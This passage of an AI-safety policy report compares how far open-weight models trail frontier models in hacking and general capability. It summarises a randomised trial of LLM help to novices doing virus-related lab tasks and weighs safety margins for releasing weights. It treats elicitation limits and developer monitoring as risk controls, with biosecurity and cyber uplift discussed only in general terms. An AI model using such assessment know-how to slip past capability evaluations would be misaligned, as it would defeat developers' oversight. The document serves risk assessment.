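|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
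| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

As Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, the general gap widened slightly between the two estimates, from about 7 points to about 8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later gave a figure at the upper end of AISI's range. That isn't evidence that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI used a different set of tests and a newer open model, GLM-5.3.

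The real gap between open and closed models may be larger. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private tests, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months could mean nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, criticizes Epoch AI's index for using simple, standard set-ups rather than the scaffolds in which developers train their models. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which models gain more from their own scaffolds.

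Even the longer estimates are short compared with the time a model stays in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its strongest hacking skills restricted to approved users. If open models continue to trail by six or seven months, anyone could download a model with similar hacking scores by about April 2027. OpenAI's vetting would still restrict access to Astra's strongest hacking skills, but an attacker who failed it could use the open model instead. AISI warns that the shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

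The same change makes the results of a marginal assessment look better over time. A developer that repeats its comparison six months after publishing a model's weights will probably find that other open models have caught up, and can report that its own now adds little risk. Meanwhile the absolute risk has gone up, because attackers can choose among several capable models and have better tools for all of them.

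### A laboratory trial of models from mid-2025

Experiments with people take longer than benchmarks, so their results are older when published. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. They ran the trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

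The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

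The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that a participant with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight hindrance as well as a doubling.

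By then, leading models already outscored experts on several written biology tests. In the laboratory, though, the novices had to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the advice by hand. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but ordered the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

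OpenAI raised its biology rating to High in 2025, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that forecasters had underestimated how much models help novices. But the trial, run the same year, found no clear increase in completed work. A developer can reasonably adopt a High rating as a precaution, but the rating doesn't measure uplift.

The trial is also out of date as evidence about current models, which may give fewer wrong sequences. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, did better than its predecessor on research tasks with biology software. But that is another test score, and the trial is a good reason not to assume that the model would help a novice in the lab. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with newer models to find out, and those too would be months old by the time the results came out.

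### What a developer can do after a bad retest

Suppose a developer repeats its tests six months after release with a new scaffold, and the model now crosses a dangerous threshold. A developer that hosts the model can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer may also have anticipated the problem from its records of how customers used the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore think developers who monitor use and respond to it may need smaller margins.

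If the developer has already published the weights, it can't withdraw the model in response to the same result. It can still warn defenders, help them repair the software that the model can attack, and keep the next model closed. But the copies already downloaded will work with every scaffold that anyone publishes later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* identifies this as a problem for any assessment that tries to set an upper limit on danger by imitating the strongest attacker, because future attackers may have methods that the tester doesn't know.

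The margin for a hosted model therefore has to last until the next test, while the margin for open weights has to last as long as attackers would want to use the model. If better open models appear every few months, most attackers will switch to them, and later improvements to the old model will matter less. The old model stays attractive if it is cheaper to run or if developers keep the weights of newer models closed.

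### The cost of a wide margin

A wide margin also blocks models that would have done no harm. Suppose a developer withholds any model that doubles a novice's chance of success in the laboratory, and multiplies the measured effect by 1.5 as a margin. Hong and colleagues estimated an effect of 1.4, which the margin would raise to 2.1. The developer would withhold a model with that effect, even though the trial found no significant increase in finished work. Users would then be unable to adapt the model to their needs or work on it together, two advantages of open weights that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions.

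Adding a margin may also count the same caution twice if the test already overstates the danger. METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents do in practice, because the agents it has studied rarely did as well in real settings. Some could solve hour-long programming tasks but still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR's own attempt to improve GPT-4 gained only 8 points, which suggests that a well-elicited model may need a smaller margin than the largest gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey would imply.

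This is a strong argument against using one wide margin for every model and every risk. It is weaker for hacking, where an agent can act without needing a novice to carry out the steps and scores have risen faster than forecasters expected. It is also weaker for open weights, because the developer can't take them back if the margin turns out to have been too narrow. If the margin was too wide, the developer can publish the weights a few months later, and users will have gone without them for those months.
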